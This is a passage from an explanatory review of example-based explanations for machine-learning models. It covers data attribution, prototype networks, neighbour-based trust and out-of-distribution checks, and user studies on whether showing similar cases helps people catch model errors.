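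Influence estimates can also miss the true source. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents each answer came from. TRAK, a gradient method, recovered about 90 per cent of the sources when each fact had one document, but less than 10 per cent when each had 50. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the query reduced its success to almost nothing. BM25, which matches keywords, did well throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive names.

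Part of the problem is that the usual training loss multiplies the gradient for each word by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. Once the model gives the words stating a fact a probability of 99 per cent, their gradients are multiplied by only 0.01, and averaging over the whole document dilutes the signal further. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring words improved recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points. Repetition causes another problem, which a better formula cannot fix. If 50 documents state the same fact, deleting one leaves 49, so each has almost no influence when influence is defined by removal, even though together they are the only source of the answer.

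The best-known public tool, described in *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), looks for matching text and doesn't try to measure influence. It finds stretches of an answer that appear word for word anywhere in the 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) on which the OLMo models trained. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows documents that contain them, typically in under five seconds. If the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a web page with the same phrase and check its source. This largely answers Dodge's worry about the size of the data, at least for developers who publish theirs. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that the tool could expose personal information, and that users shouldn't treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

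*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on a model's moral judgements and found that 86 per cent of the matching text was in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and only about 1 per cent in the decision. The low figure for the decision doesn't mean that training had little effect on it, since a word or two leaves little room for a long match. But matching text can't explain the decision, which is the part of the answer a reader most wants explained.

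Newer systems still have this limit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents a model designed to be understandable, but it traces training data by searching for passages with similar representations. The paper calls this a proxy for influence, not a faithful or causal account.

### Networks that compare with stored examples

Another approach is to make the comparison part of the prediction. ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, classifies images by comparing small regions with prototypes, which are regions of training images that the network treats as typical of a class. A network first turns the image into a grid of representations, one for each region. It then measures the distance d from every region to every prototype and converts it into a similarity score:

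s = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a distance of 1 scores 0.7. The network keeps each prototype's best score anywhere in the image, multiplies it by a weight for each class, and adds up the results. The class with the highest total wins.

During training, the prototypes are lists of numbers. In a late step, the program replaces each one with the representation of the nearest region from a training image of its class, so that the display can show a real picture. A user might see the head of the bird being classified next to the head of a bird from a training image, with the score that the network used. Because that score is part of how the network made its prediction, this explanation has a much stronger claim to faithfulness than one from a separate search.

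However, the display usually shows only the highest-scoring prototypes, which may not be enough to determine the prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image 1 | Score in image 2 |
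|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The royal beak is the highest-scoring prototype in both images. In image 1, the scores total 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts a royal penguin. In image 2, they total 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so it predicts an emperor. A display limited to the top prototype would show a royal beak as the explanation for both predictions, including the emperor.

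Soria and colleagues calculated how many of the top prototypes a display would need to show to guarantee the prediction. For 200 bird species, the average was 239 (217 for correct predictions and 352 for wrong ones), compared with about ten in a typical display. The standard is strict because the prediction must hold for every combination of scores that the display leaves open, including some that no real photograph would produce. Ten prototypes may describe most of the reasoning in practice, but a user can't tell from the display whether the omitted ones would have changed the answer. A follow-up paper, *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026), extended the method to newer networks that use cosine similarity or probability distributions.

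### What the network counts as looking alike

Even a complete list of prototypes can mislead, because the network's score measures similarity in its own representation, while the user compares the pictures by eye. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) altered photographs of birds with noise too faint for people to notice. ProtoPNet still identified the species correctly, but it now matched a prototype of a bird's head to the stomach of the bird in the photograph, with a very high score.

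That noise was designed to fool the network, so we can learn little from it about ordinary use. Their other experiment is more realistic. They saved the training images of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as could happen if a developer collected images from different sources. The network gave high scores to compressed test images of those species, but the scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to people. The network had learned to rely partly on traces of the compression. A user would have seen two similar birds and concluded that the plumage matched. Hoffmann and colleagues don't reject prototypes in general, and they found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

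Studies with people suggest that the mismatch is common. In *HIVE* (2021), participants' similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the scores from ProtoTree, a related network that arranges prototypes in a decision tree. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) collected human judgements on 1,984 pairs of prototypes and matching image regions. People considered the prototype and region conceptually close in 40 per cent of ProtoPNet's pairs and 43 per cent of those from the best network tested.

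In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the bird prototypes in a newer network, ProtoViT, with the closest matching regions from photographs of cars. After some further training, the best version still identified 85.7 per cent of birds correctly, against 87.2 per cent with bird prototypes. One bird's eye matched a car headlight with a score of 3.23 out of 4. The network still used these comparisons to compute its predictions, so in a narrow sense the explanation remained faithful. But the prototypes seem to work as reference points in the network's representation, and a headlight can serve almost as well as an eye. When the prototype is a bird, people naturally assume that the match is based on the resemblance they see, and nothing in the display would correct them.

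Some recent designs make it easier to trust the calculation behind a prediction. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), the score for each class is an exact sum of contributions from parts of the object and pairs of parts, and each contribution depends only on the region shown as its source. A user can therefore rely on the display for how much a wing contributed. The display also puts each part beside the same part in training images of the predicted class, but these pictures are illustrations, because the network compared the part with a learned prototype. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, likewise treats using prototypes to make a prediction and making them understandable as separate design choices.

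A developer can find out what a match depends on by changing the image and measuring the similarity score again. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these networks, notes that the score alone doesn't show whether colour or shape produced it, and recommends such controlled changes. If recolouring a red bird blue removes its match with a red prototype, the display should include a note that the match depended on colour.

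## Can disagreement among neighbours reveal a wrong prediction?

Neighbours that contradict a prediction explain it poorly, but they may help someone check whether it is wrong. A check has to separate predictions that are probably wrong from those that are probably right, even if it doesn't show how the model works. It is worth adding only if it does this better than the confidence figure most models already provide.

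### The trust score

One such check is the trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. It compares two distances:

trust score = d(present case, nearest past case with any other outcome) / d(present case, nearest past case with the predicted outcome)

The top of the fraction is the distance to the nearest past case whose outcome differs from the prediction. A score below 1 is a warning, because it means the closest past case had a different outcome from the one predicted.

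The insurer's model predicts that Sarah will not have an accident. By weighted distance, Claire, who had an accident, is 1.12 from Sarah, and driver B, who didn't, is 1.0 from her. Sarah's trust score is therefore 1.1, which weakly supports the prediction. By raw distance, Claire is only 0.7 away, so the score falls to 0.7, a warning that the prediction may be wrong. The model and its prediction are the same in both calculations.

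A single stray record could determine the score, so the program first removes the most isolated cases with each outcome. It measures how far each case is from its k-th nearest neighbour with the same outcome, and drops a chosen fraction with the largest distances. If the insurer used k = 1 and dropped one driver in five, the program would remove drivers D and F, and Sarah's score would stay the same. The filter can also catch some recording errors, because a driver recorded with the wrong outcome is often far from the drivers who really had that outcome.

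Jiang and colleagues proved that, with enough data and well-behaved classes, a high score means the model probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably doesn't. But even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, so a high score doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

In tests on five standard datasets with relatively few features, the trust score identified both correct and incorrect predictions better than the models' own confidence did. Its advantage shrank as the model became more accurate. On four image datasets, it gave little or no improvement.

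### Checking every layer

A neural network computes one representation per layer, and the trust score uses only one of them at a time. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) searches for neighbours at every layer. If an image's neighbours are pandas in the early layers and school buses in the later ones, the prediction may be wrong.

For each possible label, their program counts the neighbours, across all layers, that have a different label. It then compares the count with those for held-out images whose labels are known:

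p(label) = share of held-out images with at least as many disagreeing neighbours

The program predicts the label with the highest p, and that value is the prediction's credibility. Suppose a network has four layers and the program retrieves 75 neighbours at each, or 300 in all. For a new image, the best-supported label is "8", but 60 neighbours have other labels. If 45 of 750 held-out images had 60 or more neighbours whose labels differed from the image's true label, the credibility of "8" is 45/750, or 6 per cent.

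Papernot and McDaniel tested a network trained on handwritten digits on images of letters, which it could not label correctly. The average credibility was 6 per cent, while the network's average confidence was 33 per cent. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the figures were 9 and 31 per cent. This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because credibility is a rank among held-out images and can be low for ordinary images too.

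Papernot and McDaniel also searched the test data for predictions that had high credibility but conflicted with the recorded label. They found several images that were ambiguous or that people had labelled wrongly. Disagreement with the label can therefore point to an error in the data instead of one in the model.

Disagreement among neighbours also doesn't reveal the right answer. In an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance*, a network that had learned only the digits 0 to 5 labelled an 8 as a 3. The image was closer to the stored 2s than to the stored 3s, which was a good reason to doubt the label, but 2 was also wrong.

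### Fraud alerts at a Dutch bank

Banks use models to flag suspicious transactions, and analysts then decide which alerts are real. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) designed a display of neighbours for this task in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*. An earlier study of theirs suggested that explaining the model's reasons did not, on its own, help analysts make better decisions.

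They compared four ways of measuring distance. One used the raw features, and two weighted the features by their importance, either overall or for the transaction in question. The fourth used SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the model's score. If the model treats transactions above $10,000 differently, payments of $9,990 and $10,010 could have very different SHAP values even though their raw features are almost identical.

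The analyst saw the retrieved transactions as dots on a scatter plot, with similar ones close together and colours showing which were actually fraudulent. A slider changed the number of neighbours. Weerts and colleagues recommend a separate colour for transactions whose true status nobody has verified.

To estimate how useful this would be, they simulated an analyst with a formula that set suspicion equal to the frequency of fraud among the neighbours, weighting each neighbour by 1 divided by its distance. They then used data from the bank and three public datasets to test whether this suspicion score ranked real cases above false alarms better than the model's own confidence did.

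Weerts and colleagues report that the simulated analyst mostly did better on three of the four datasets, including the bank's. On the bank's data and one other dataset, the improvement typically required at least 20 neighbours, so showing only the most similar transaction would not have been enough. Ignoring the distances gave the worst results on every dataset, and SHAP distance was usually the best way to retrieve cases. Some of the gain may have come from extra data, because the case library included records the model was not trained on.

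Four of the bank's fraud analysts also tried the display. On average, they rated its usefulness 5.64 out of 7 and gave it 5.96 on a second scale, which seems to have measured ease of use. The study did not measure whether they caught more fraud or dismissed more false alarms.

### Far from everything in the library

Neighbours can agree with a prediction even when they are nothing like the present case. Suppose a courier who drives 5,000 miles a month, half of them at night, applies to Sarah's insurer, and the model predicts an accident. By weighted distance, the nearest driver who had an accident is F, 38.0 away, and the nearest who didn't is G, 40.9 away. Both distances are enormous, but the trust score depends only on their ratio, so the courier's score is 1.1, the same as Sarah's.

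The distance to the neighbours is a better warning here. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) scaled the representations to length 1 and measured the distance from a new image to its k-th nearest training image. They flagged the image as unfamiliar if that distance exceeded a threshold, which they set so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed. This method requires no examples of unfamiliar images, which helps because developers can rarely predict what those will be.

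With a network trained on ten kinds of object, the method wrongly accepted an average of 29 per cent of images across five other collections, compared with 58 per cent for a threshold on the network's own confidence. Training the network to give images of the same class more similar internal representations reduced the method's rate to 11 per cent.

*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) uses a similar rule, accepting a prediction only if more than a set number of stored images lie within a set distance. An insurer could require, for example, at least 20 past drivers within a distance of 2.5 from the applicant, and refer all other applicants to a person. Hubs can undermine checks based on the k-th neighbour because, according to *CORE* (2026), they can make unfamiliar inputs look deceptively close to the training data.

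### Compared with the model's own confidence

Much recent evidence is discouraging for neighbour-based checks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that, in careful evaluations, elaborate scores have rarely beaten simple confidence scores at catching a model's errors.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 20 scores in 385 settings, pairing each of five image classifiers with 77 sets of difficult images, including corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of objects. The table gives averages for three of the classifiers. Each figure is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong prediction as less trustworthy than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would get 50 per cent.

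| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 85.4% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Trust score (2018) | 82.6% | 83.6% | 80.7% |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour (2022) | 49.4% | 52.5% | 68.4% |
| Distance to the decision boundary (fDBD, 2024) | 81.5% | 83.0% | 81.1% |
| Distance to class averages (RMDS++, 2025) | 65.6% | 81.2% | 78.3% |
| Confidence combined with neighbours (CANARY, 2026) | 85.5% | 85.8% | 84.1% |

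By this measure, the trust score matched or beat confidence in only 17 of the 385 settings. Another measure tracks the errors that remain as the system withholds its least trusted predictions, and by that measure the trust score matched or beat confidence in 130. Distance to the k-th neighbour did about as well as guessing for two of the three classifiers in the table. It was designed to find unfamiliar images, but familiar images can also be mislabelled. An ordinary photograph of a dog may be close to hundreds of training images and still be assigned the wrong breed.

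Shin and Kim also explain why neighbours add so little. Most of the distance between representations reflects how clearly an image falls into one class, which the classifier's confidence already reflects. Their method, CANARY, removes the 512 main directions in which the training images vary. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class, then combines that distance with the model's confidence.

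CANARY matched or beat confidence alone in 379 settings by the first measure and 382 by the second. But the gains in the table are all below one percentage point, and for the main classifiers confidence had 70 to 95 per cent of the weight. The neighbours helped most where the model's confidence was unreliable.

Carelessly combining distance with confidence can make errors harder to find than using confidence alone. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested one network on 10,000 photographs, and the network mislabelled 708. Reviewing the 1,000 predictions with the lowest confidence would catch 425 of these errors, while reviewing the 1,000 farthest from the average image of their predicted class would catch 247. Choosing 1,000 by a score that combined confidence, a related measure called entropy, and distance would catch 422. The 5,000 predictions that this score ranked as most trustworthy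 included 34 errors, compared with eight when ranked by confidence alone. This is a single small test, and it used distance to a class average, not to individual neighbours.

Both of these studies used only images, where the trust score had already shown little advantage, so they don't overturn its better results on data with fewer features, such as insurance or bank records. A developer working with such records can use cases with known outcomes to test whether comparing neighbours identifies more errors than using the model's confidence.

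### When the neighbours are wrong together

A check based on disagreement can't catch an error that all the neighbours share. Scattered errors are fairly harmless. If 9 per cent of recorded outcomes are wrong at random, six or more of ten neighbours will be wrong only about once in 12,000 cases. But if one clinic entered the wrong diagnosis for every patient with a certain rash, the ten nearest neighbours of the next such patient could all be wrong. A model trained on those records would probably make the same mistake, and the neighbours' recorded outcomes would match it. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) similarly warns that when you count how many neighbouring inputs a classifier labels the same way, the count may be high because everything in the area has the same wrong label.

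Labelling errors also make it harder to recognise unfamiliar cases. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) reports that when 9 per cent of a network's training labels were wrong, the median performance of the detection methods it tested fell by more than 5 per cent. Distance to neighbours was among the less affected methods.

An attacker who alters an input can target the neighbour check as well as the model. Papernot and McDaniel's method recovered the correct label for many altered images when the attack had targeted only the network. They then altered images so that the network's early representations of them resembled those of another class. This changed the method's answer for 20 per cent of handwritten digits and 70 per cent of house numbers, though the successful alterations often made the images ambiguous to people too. *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) later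 found that the method was not robust on a standard network for classifying everyday objects. Agreement among neighbours is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is correct when someone, such as a fraudster, has a motive to fool the system.

A network may map familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same place in its representation, a problem that *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes as feature collapse. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so their representations overlapped heavily. A distance-based check ranked a dog as less familiar than an image from the training classes 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

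If the network placed a picture of a dog in the middle of the cat cluster, the picture would have a high trust score and many close neighbours, all of them cats. Adding more cats to the library wouldn't reveal the mistake. Searching with a different representation might, because it may have kept the difference that the classifier discarded. Showing the pictures to a person would also reveal it, because anyone can see that a dog is not a cat. This would work less well for two diseases that look alike on a scan, because the person may be no better than the network at telling them apart.

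## Do people decide better when they see similar cases?

Someone who looks at the retrieved cases can sometimes spot a model's mistake, for example when the input shows a dog and the retrieved cases are all cats. Researchers have tested whether people do this in practice by measuring how much people like or trust an explanation, whether they can predict what the model will do, how many correct decisions they make, and how often they accept wrong predictions. Results on one measure don't reliably predict results on the others, because people can like an explanation that leads them to accept mistakes.

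### What people like

In 2003, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey showed people predictions of whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. Each prediction came with a similar past case, a rule or no explanation, and people rated how convincing it was. According to Gates, Leake and Wilkerson in *Cases are King*, the ratings were much higher with cases than with rules. But this doesn't show that cases help people decide better, since a wrong prediction can also be convincing.

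Gates and colleagues used the same kind of task to compare ways of displaying a case. The 89 people who completed the experiment, most with a background in science or engineering, each rated 12 predictions. The system found neighbours in data from 85 real drinkers leaving a pub. Participants saw the nearest neighbour either alone or with a table of similarities and differences, a written comparison, or the nearest unlike neighbour. They rated on five-point scales whether the explanation helped them assess the system's decision, whether it was convincing, and whether they would trust the system in future.

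Adding the nearest unlike neighbour lowered ratings of convincingness and trust by about 0.3 points each, compared with showing the nearest neighbour alone. People found the display with the table more helpful for assessing the decision than the one with the unlike neighbour, rating it about 0.4 points higher.

Gates and colleagues describe the unlike neighbour as detrimental. But about half of the 12 predictions were wrong, and participants weren't told which, so a display that makes people trust such a system less may be useful. The experiment can't settle this, because participants only rated the explanations and didn't have to decide whether each prediction was right. Gates and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues, in which an unlike neighbour made little difference overall but was useful when people thought the recommendation was wrong.

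People's opinion of case-based explanations also depends on which other styles of explanation they have seen. In one online experiment by Binns and colleagues, 325 people each judged 12 decisions, such as a refused loan. Each person saw the same style of explanation every time, or none at all, and the style made little difference to how just they found the decisions. In another experiment, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same applicant, each giving a different style of explanation. These participants judged the process less fair, and the factors less appropriate, with a case-based explanation than with one that listed which changes would have altered the decision.

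Interviews with 19 other people suggest a reason. Some were happier with a refusal if they could see what the applicant might have done differently, and Sarah can't learn that from Claire's accident. One participant objected that Joel's poor performance in a job didn't mean Jing would perform badly too, which was a fair criticism of an explanation that described only one past case. A count of identical defendants also got the lowest fairness ratings in the recidivism study, though the evidence there was weak.

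These results don't really contradict the 2003 experiment, because the two studies asked about different things. Cunningham's participants judged whether a prediction about a drinker was convincing, while those in the later study judged whether it was just to refuse someone a loan or a cheap premium. A past case can be good evidence that Sarah will have an accident but still seem a poor reason to charge her more.

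### Predicting what the model will do

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) tested how well people understood a fictional system that advised a person with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. The participants did not have diabetes. Each situation listed three factors, such as planned exercise, hours of sleep or the temperature. Participants first saw the system's advice in 18 situations, along with a rule, an example or no explanation. They then predicted its advice in 30 new situations.

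According to the summary of results that Dodge quotes, rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system. The summary mentions no such gain for examples. You would expect this, because the system did follow rules, such as advising a higher dose after less than six hours of sleep. A rule can state that cut-off, but an example of someone who slept for five hours doesn't show whether it is six hours or seven.

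People can also remember earlier cases and compare new ones with them. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting how a model would classify items such as wines. Each item had five features, but students who received no explanation concentrated on only some of them. Some students who saw an importance score for each feature compared the item with earlier ones on the highest-scoring features. One chose a label because they remembered "similar values" from a previous example.

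Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model of how people decide. It predicts people's answers with a similarity-weighted frequency, like the one for Sarah's neighbours, except that the weights also depend on memory:

w = e^(−αd) / √t

where d is the distance between the remembered example and the present case, α controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and t is the time since the person saw the example. An example from four minutes ago therefore has half the weight of an equally similar one from a minute ago. Once an example becomes too old, the model treats it as forgotten.

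They compared the memory model with the answers of 335 people online. For people who saw no explanations, the model assigned a typical probability of about 63 per cent to the answers they chose, compared with 56 per cent for an ordinary nearest-neighbour program. On a measure that penalises extra adjustable settings, the two scored almost the same (26.0 against 26.7, where lower is better). The interviews are therefore better evidence that people reason from remembered examples than the model's fit is.

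None of these participants saw a display of retrieved cases, so the study doesn't show how people would use one. It does suggest that a display could help by supplying relevant cases that people have forgotten, but that people may compare those cases on only two or three features, however many the display lists.

### Neighbours against heat maps

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) measured whether neighbours help people catch a network's mistakes. They asked 320 people online to judge whether the network had labelled photographs correctly. About half saw photographs from 1,000 categories, including animals and everyday objects, and the rest saw dogs of 120 breeds. Everyone saw the network's label and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the parts of the photograph that mattered to the label, while others saw the three most similar training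 photographs that had the predicted label.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct decisions, 1,000 categories | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Three neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

People did significantly better with neighbours than with GradCAM heat maps on the 1,000 categories, but Nguyen and colleagues report no significant advantage over seeing only the model's confidence. On the dogs, people who saw neighbours did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence.

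Before each question, every group also saw a definition of the label and three random photographs from that category. The comparison therefore tests whether similar examples are more useful than typical ones. A group shown no examples might have done worse.

All the neighbours had the predicted label, so only their appearance could reveal that the label was wrong. When the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, for example, the neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. Comparing appearance works less well with dogs, because when the network is wrong, it often confuses breeds that look almost the same to most people, such as a mountain dog and a Gordon setter.

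The mix of photographs also made the neighbours look worse than they would in ordinary use. Only a third of the network's labels were correct. Another third were ordinary mistakes, and the rest were mistakes the researchers caused by adding faint noise to the photographs. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, more often than any of the groups judging dogs.

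When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered photographs and weighted the others by how often they occur in the original data, people shown neighbours decided correctly about dogs 82.9 per cent of the time. A rule that accepted any label with at least 50 per cent confidence scored 81.1 per cent, and people without neighbours did worse than the rule. People shown neighbours may have done better partly because people who see explanations tend to accept more labels. Accepting more labels helps with ordinary dog photographs, since the network labels about 71 per cent of them correctly and with high confidence, but it hurts when most labels are wrong.

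The researchers repeated the 1,000-category test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7 per cent of the time, and the five who saw heat maps 68.0 per cent. With such small groups, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −2 to 19 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The experts with neighbours did about as well as the public, who had scored 76.1 per cent, so knowing how a network works apparently doesn't help much in recognising what is in a photograph.

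### Two neighbours and the model's record

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) gave people more information about each neighbour. Half of their 26 participants judged whether someone in the United States earned more than $50,000, using details such as age, education and occupation. The other half read short biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five.

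Participants first made 16 decisions alone. They then made the same decisions again with the model's predictions, thinking aloud. For eight decisions, they saw how much each feature or word had contributed to the prediction. For the other eight, they saw the two nearest training cases, each with its true outcome and the model's prediction for it.

| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
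| Person with prediction and feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with prediction and two neighbours | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| Model alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Copying the nearest neighbour's true outcome would have been right 63 per cent of the time for income and 60 per cent for profession, so participants must have done more than that. In the biography task, one participant mistook a teacher for a psychologist, then changed the answer after noticing that one of the neighbours mentioned the same organisation. Another participant said that the highlighted words in the other display made them "think less", whereas the neighbours left people free to read the biography first.

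The sample was small, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. The improvement over working alone was significant for professions (p = 0.04) but only marginally significant for income (p = 0.07). Thinking aloud may also have made participants pay more attention than they normally would.

In the published counts, the neighbours helped people when the model's prediction was wrong. Across both tasks, people who saw neighbours reached the right answer in 34 of 78 such cases, compared with 16 of 78 when they saw feature weights. The table divides the 78 cases with neighbours by whether the model had also been wrong about the two neighbours.

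| Model's predictions for the neighbours | Times shown | Person right when working alone | Person right with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Both right | 33 | 13 | 9 |

When the model had been wrong about both neighbours, people usually rejected its prediction and did better than they had alone. This warning sign was reliable in the experiment, because it never appeared next to a correct prediction. In the other 55 cases, the number of right answers fell from 23 to 14. Seeing the neighbours therefore prevented over-reliance only when the model had been wrong about both of them.

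The numbers are small and each participant made several decisions, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Still, they are a good reason to show the model's prediction next to each neighbour's true outcome. This won't always warn people when the model is wrong about their own case. Sarah's two nearest drivers by weighted distance are driver B and Claire, and the insurer's model is right about both, so the display would reassure her even if the model's prediction for her were wrong.

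### When cases make mistakes look better

In a second experiment, Van der Waa and colleagues tested whether explanations persuade people to follow bad advice. They gave the insulin system some incorrect cut-offs. For example, the correct rule was to take a higher dose when the temperature was above 26 °C, but the system used 31 °C. They counted how often people followed the advice and how often people chose the correct dose.

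According to the summary that Dodge quotes, both rules and examples seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to more correct decisions than giving no explanation. The researchers had expected examples to be persuasive because they illustrate the system's past successes, but in the income and profession tasks, the examples could also show its failures. Participants in the diabetes study had no experience managing the disease, which must have made it hard to tell whether a past situation was relevant.

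Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, chose reading handwritten digits as their task, one at which almost everyone is an expert. They showed people a network's labels, some of them wrong, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each label was correct. One group saw the three nearest training images, retrieved by a twin-system, and the other saw three unrelated digits.

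| | With neighbours | With unrelated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, first experiment (165 people) | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| Wrong labels, second experiment (184 people) | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Right labels, first experiment | 4.73 | 4.67 |

Neighbours made wrong labels seem slightly more correct, probably because they help show how a mistake arose. The difference was significant in both experiments. Neighbours had no reliable effect on how correct the right labels seemed. People still firmly disagreed with the wrong labels, rating them below 2 on average. The experiments didn't ask anyone to act on a label, so they provide little evidence that neighbours would have led people to accept a wrong one.

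The share of wrong labels had a larger effect. In the first experiment, people who saw 3 per cent errors rated the wrong labels 1.23 on average, while those who saw 30 per cent rated them 1.93. People apparently became more lenient towards individual mistakes as they saw more of them. But they trusted the system much less at 30 per cent errors than at 3 per cent, and neighbours had no significant effect on trust. Ford and colleagues conclude that the explanations made people more accepting of particular errors, but not of the system's poor performance overall.

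A later experiment added boxes around the parts of the images that had mattered most to the network's prediction. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, showed 163 people 24 photographs that a network had labelled wrongly, each paired with its nearest neighbour. Each person saw boxes on half of the pairs. In one pair, the network had labelled a pie decorated with lemons as "lemon", and the boxes marked the lemon on the pie and the flesh of a lemon in the neighbour.

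The boxes made no consistent difference across all 24 photographs. Kenny and colleagues then looked separately at seven ambiguous photographs whose wrong labels people tended to find partly reasonable. Four of these were in one of the two sets, and for those four, the boxes raised the average rating from 2.83 to 3.04.

The researchers argue that this is an improvement, because "lemon" is a defensible label for a picture with lemons in it. That holds for the pie, but the statistical evidence is weak. The researchers chose these photographs after seeing the ratings, and the result was significant (p = 0.036) only because they tested for a change in one direction. Testing for a change in either direction would have given about 0.07. Everyone saw neighbours throughout, so the experiment also can't show whether seeing them helped.

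### Why the results differ

The displays differed in how much evidence against the prediction they included. The two-neighbour display could show that the model had been wrong before, and most of its benefit came from this. In the bird experiment, showing several likely species helped people catch more errors than showing only the predicted one. But in the drink-driving experiment, people gave lower ratings to the display with an opposing case. A developer who chooses the display users like best may therefore choose one that leaves out evidence users need. Measuring both error detection and user ratings in the same experiment would show how often this happens.

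People also need to judge whether two cases are alike in a way that matters. Most of us can see that a bee-eater is not a lorikeet, but few can distinguish two similar breeds of dog. The butterfly experiment supports this explanation, because people did much better when the program chose examples using human judgements of similarity. A developer can check in advance whether users can judge similarity by hiding the model's prediction and asking them which of two past cases is more like the present one. If their choices don't help to predict the present case's true outcome, the neighbours are unlikely to help them catch errors.

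The studies also used different baselines. The gains of about ten points in the income and profession tasks were over people working without the model, while the gain of less than four points with the 1,000 categories was over people who already had the model's label and its confidence. Chen and colleagues had no group that saw the prediction without an explanation, so some of their ten points may come from the prediction itself.

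The results also depend on how often the model is wrong. Chen and colleagues deliberately included many cases that their models got wrong, so the models were right on only 62.5 per cent of the cases people saw. On ordinary test data, the models were right 80.8 per cent of the time when predicting income and 75.4 per cent when predicting profession. If people responded to right and wrong predictions as they did in the experiment, their accuracy at these rates would be roughly as follows:

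| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 67% | 63% |
| Person with prediction and feature weights | 73% | 73% |
| Person with prediction and two neighbours | 81% | 76% |
| Model alone | 81% | 75% |

The neighbours would still be clearly better than feature weights, and much better than nothing. But the person and the model together would do no better than the model alone, whereas in the experiment they beat it by almost nine points. An organisation deciding whether to keep a person in the process should therefore test the display on cases where the model makes errors at its normal rate.

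The effect of expertise is harder to assess, because participants in the studies had different kinds of expertise. The machine-learning researchers who judged photographs understood networks but were not specialists in what the photographs showed. In the income and profession study, nearly three quarters of the participants had graduate degrees, and 42 per cent considered themselves experts in machine learning. This background may have helped them see why a model's mistakes on two neighbours are a reason to doubt its next prediction. A loan officer or a nurse might need someone to explain this.

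Studies of people using similar cases in their own work don't show whether the cases help them decide better, because neither the trial at the Dutch bank nor the study of Stanford's consultation service measured whether the cases led to better results.

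## What changes when a language model retrieves and describes the cases?

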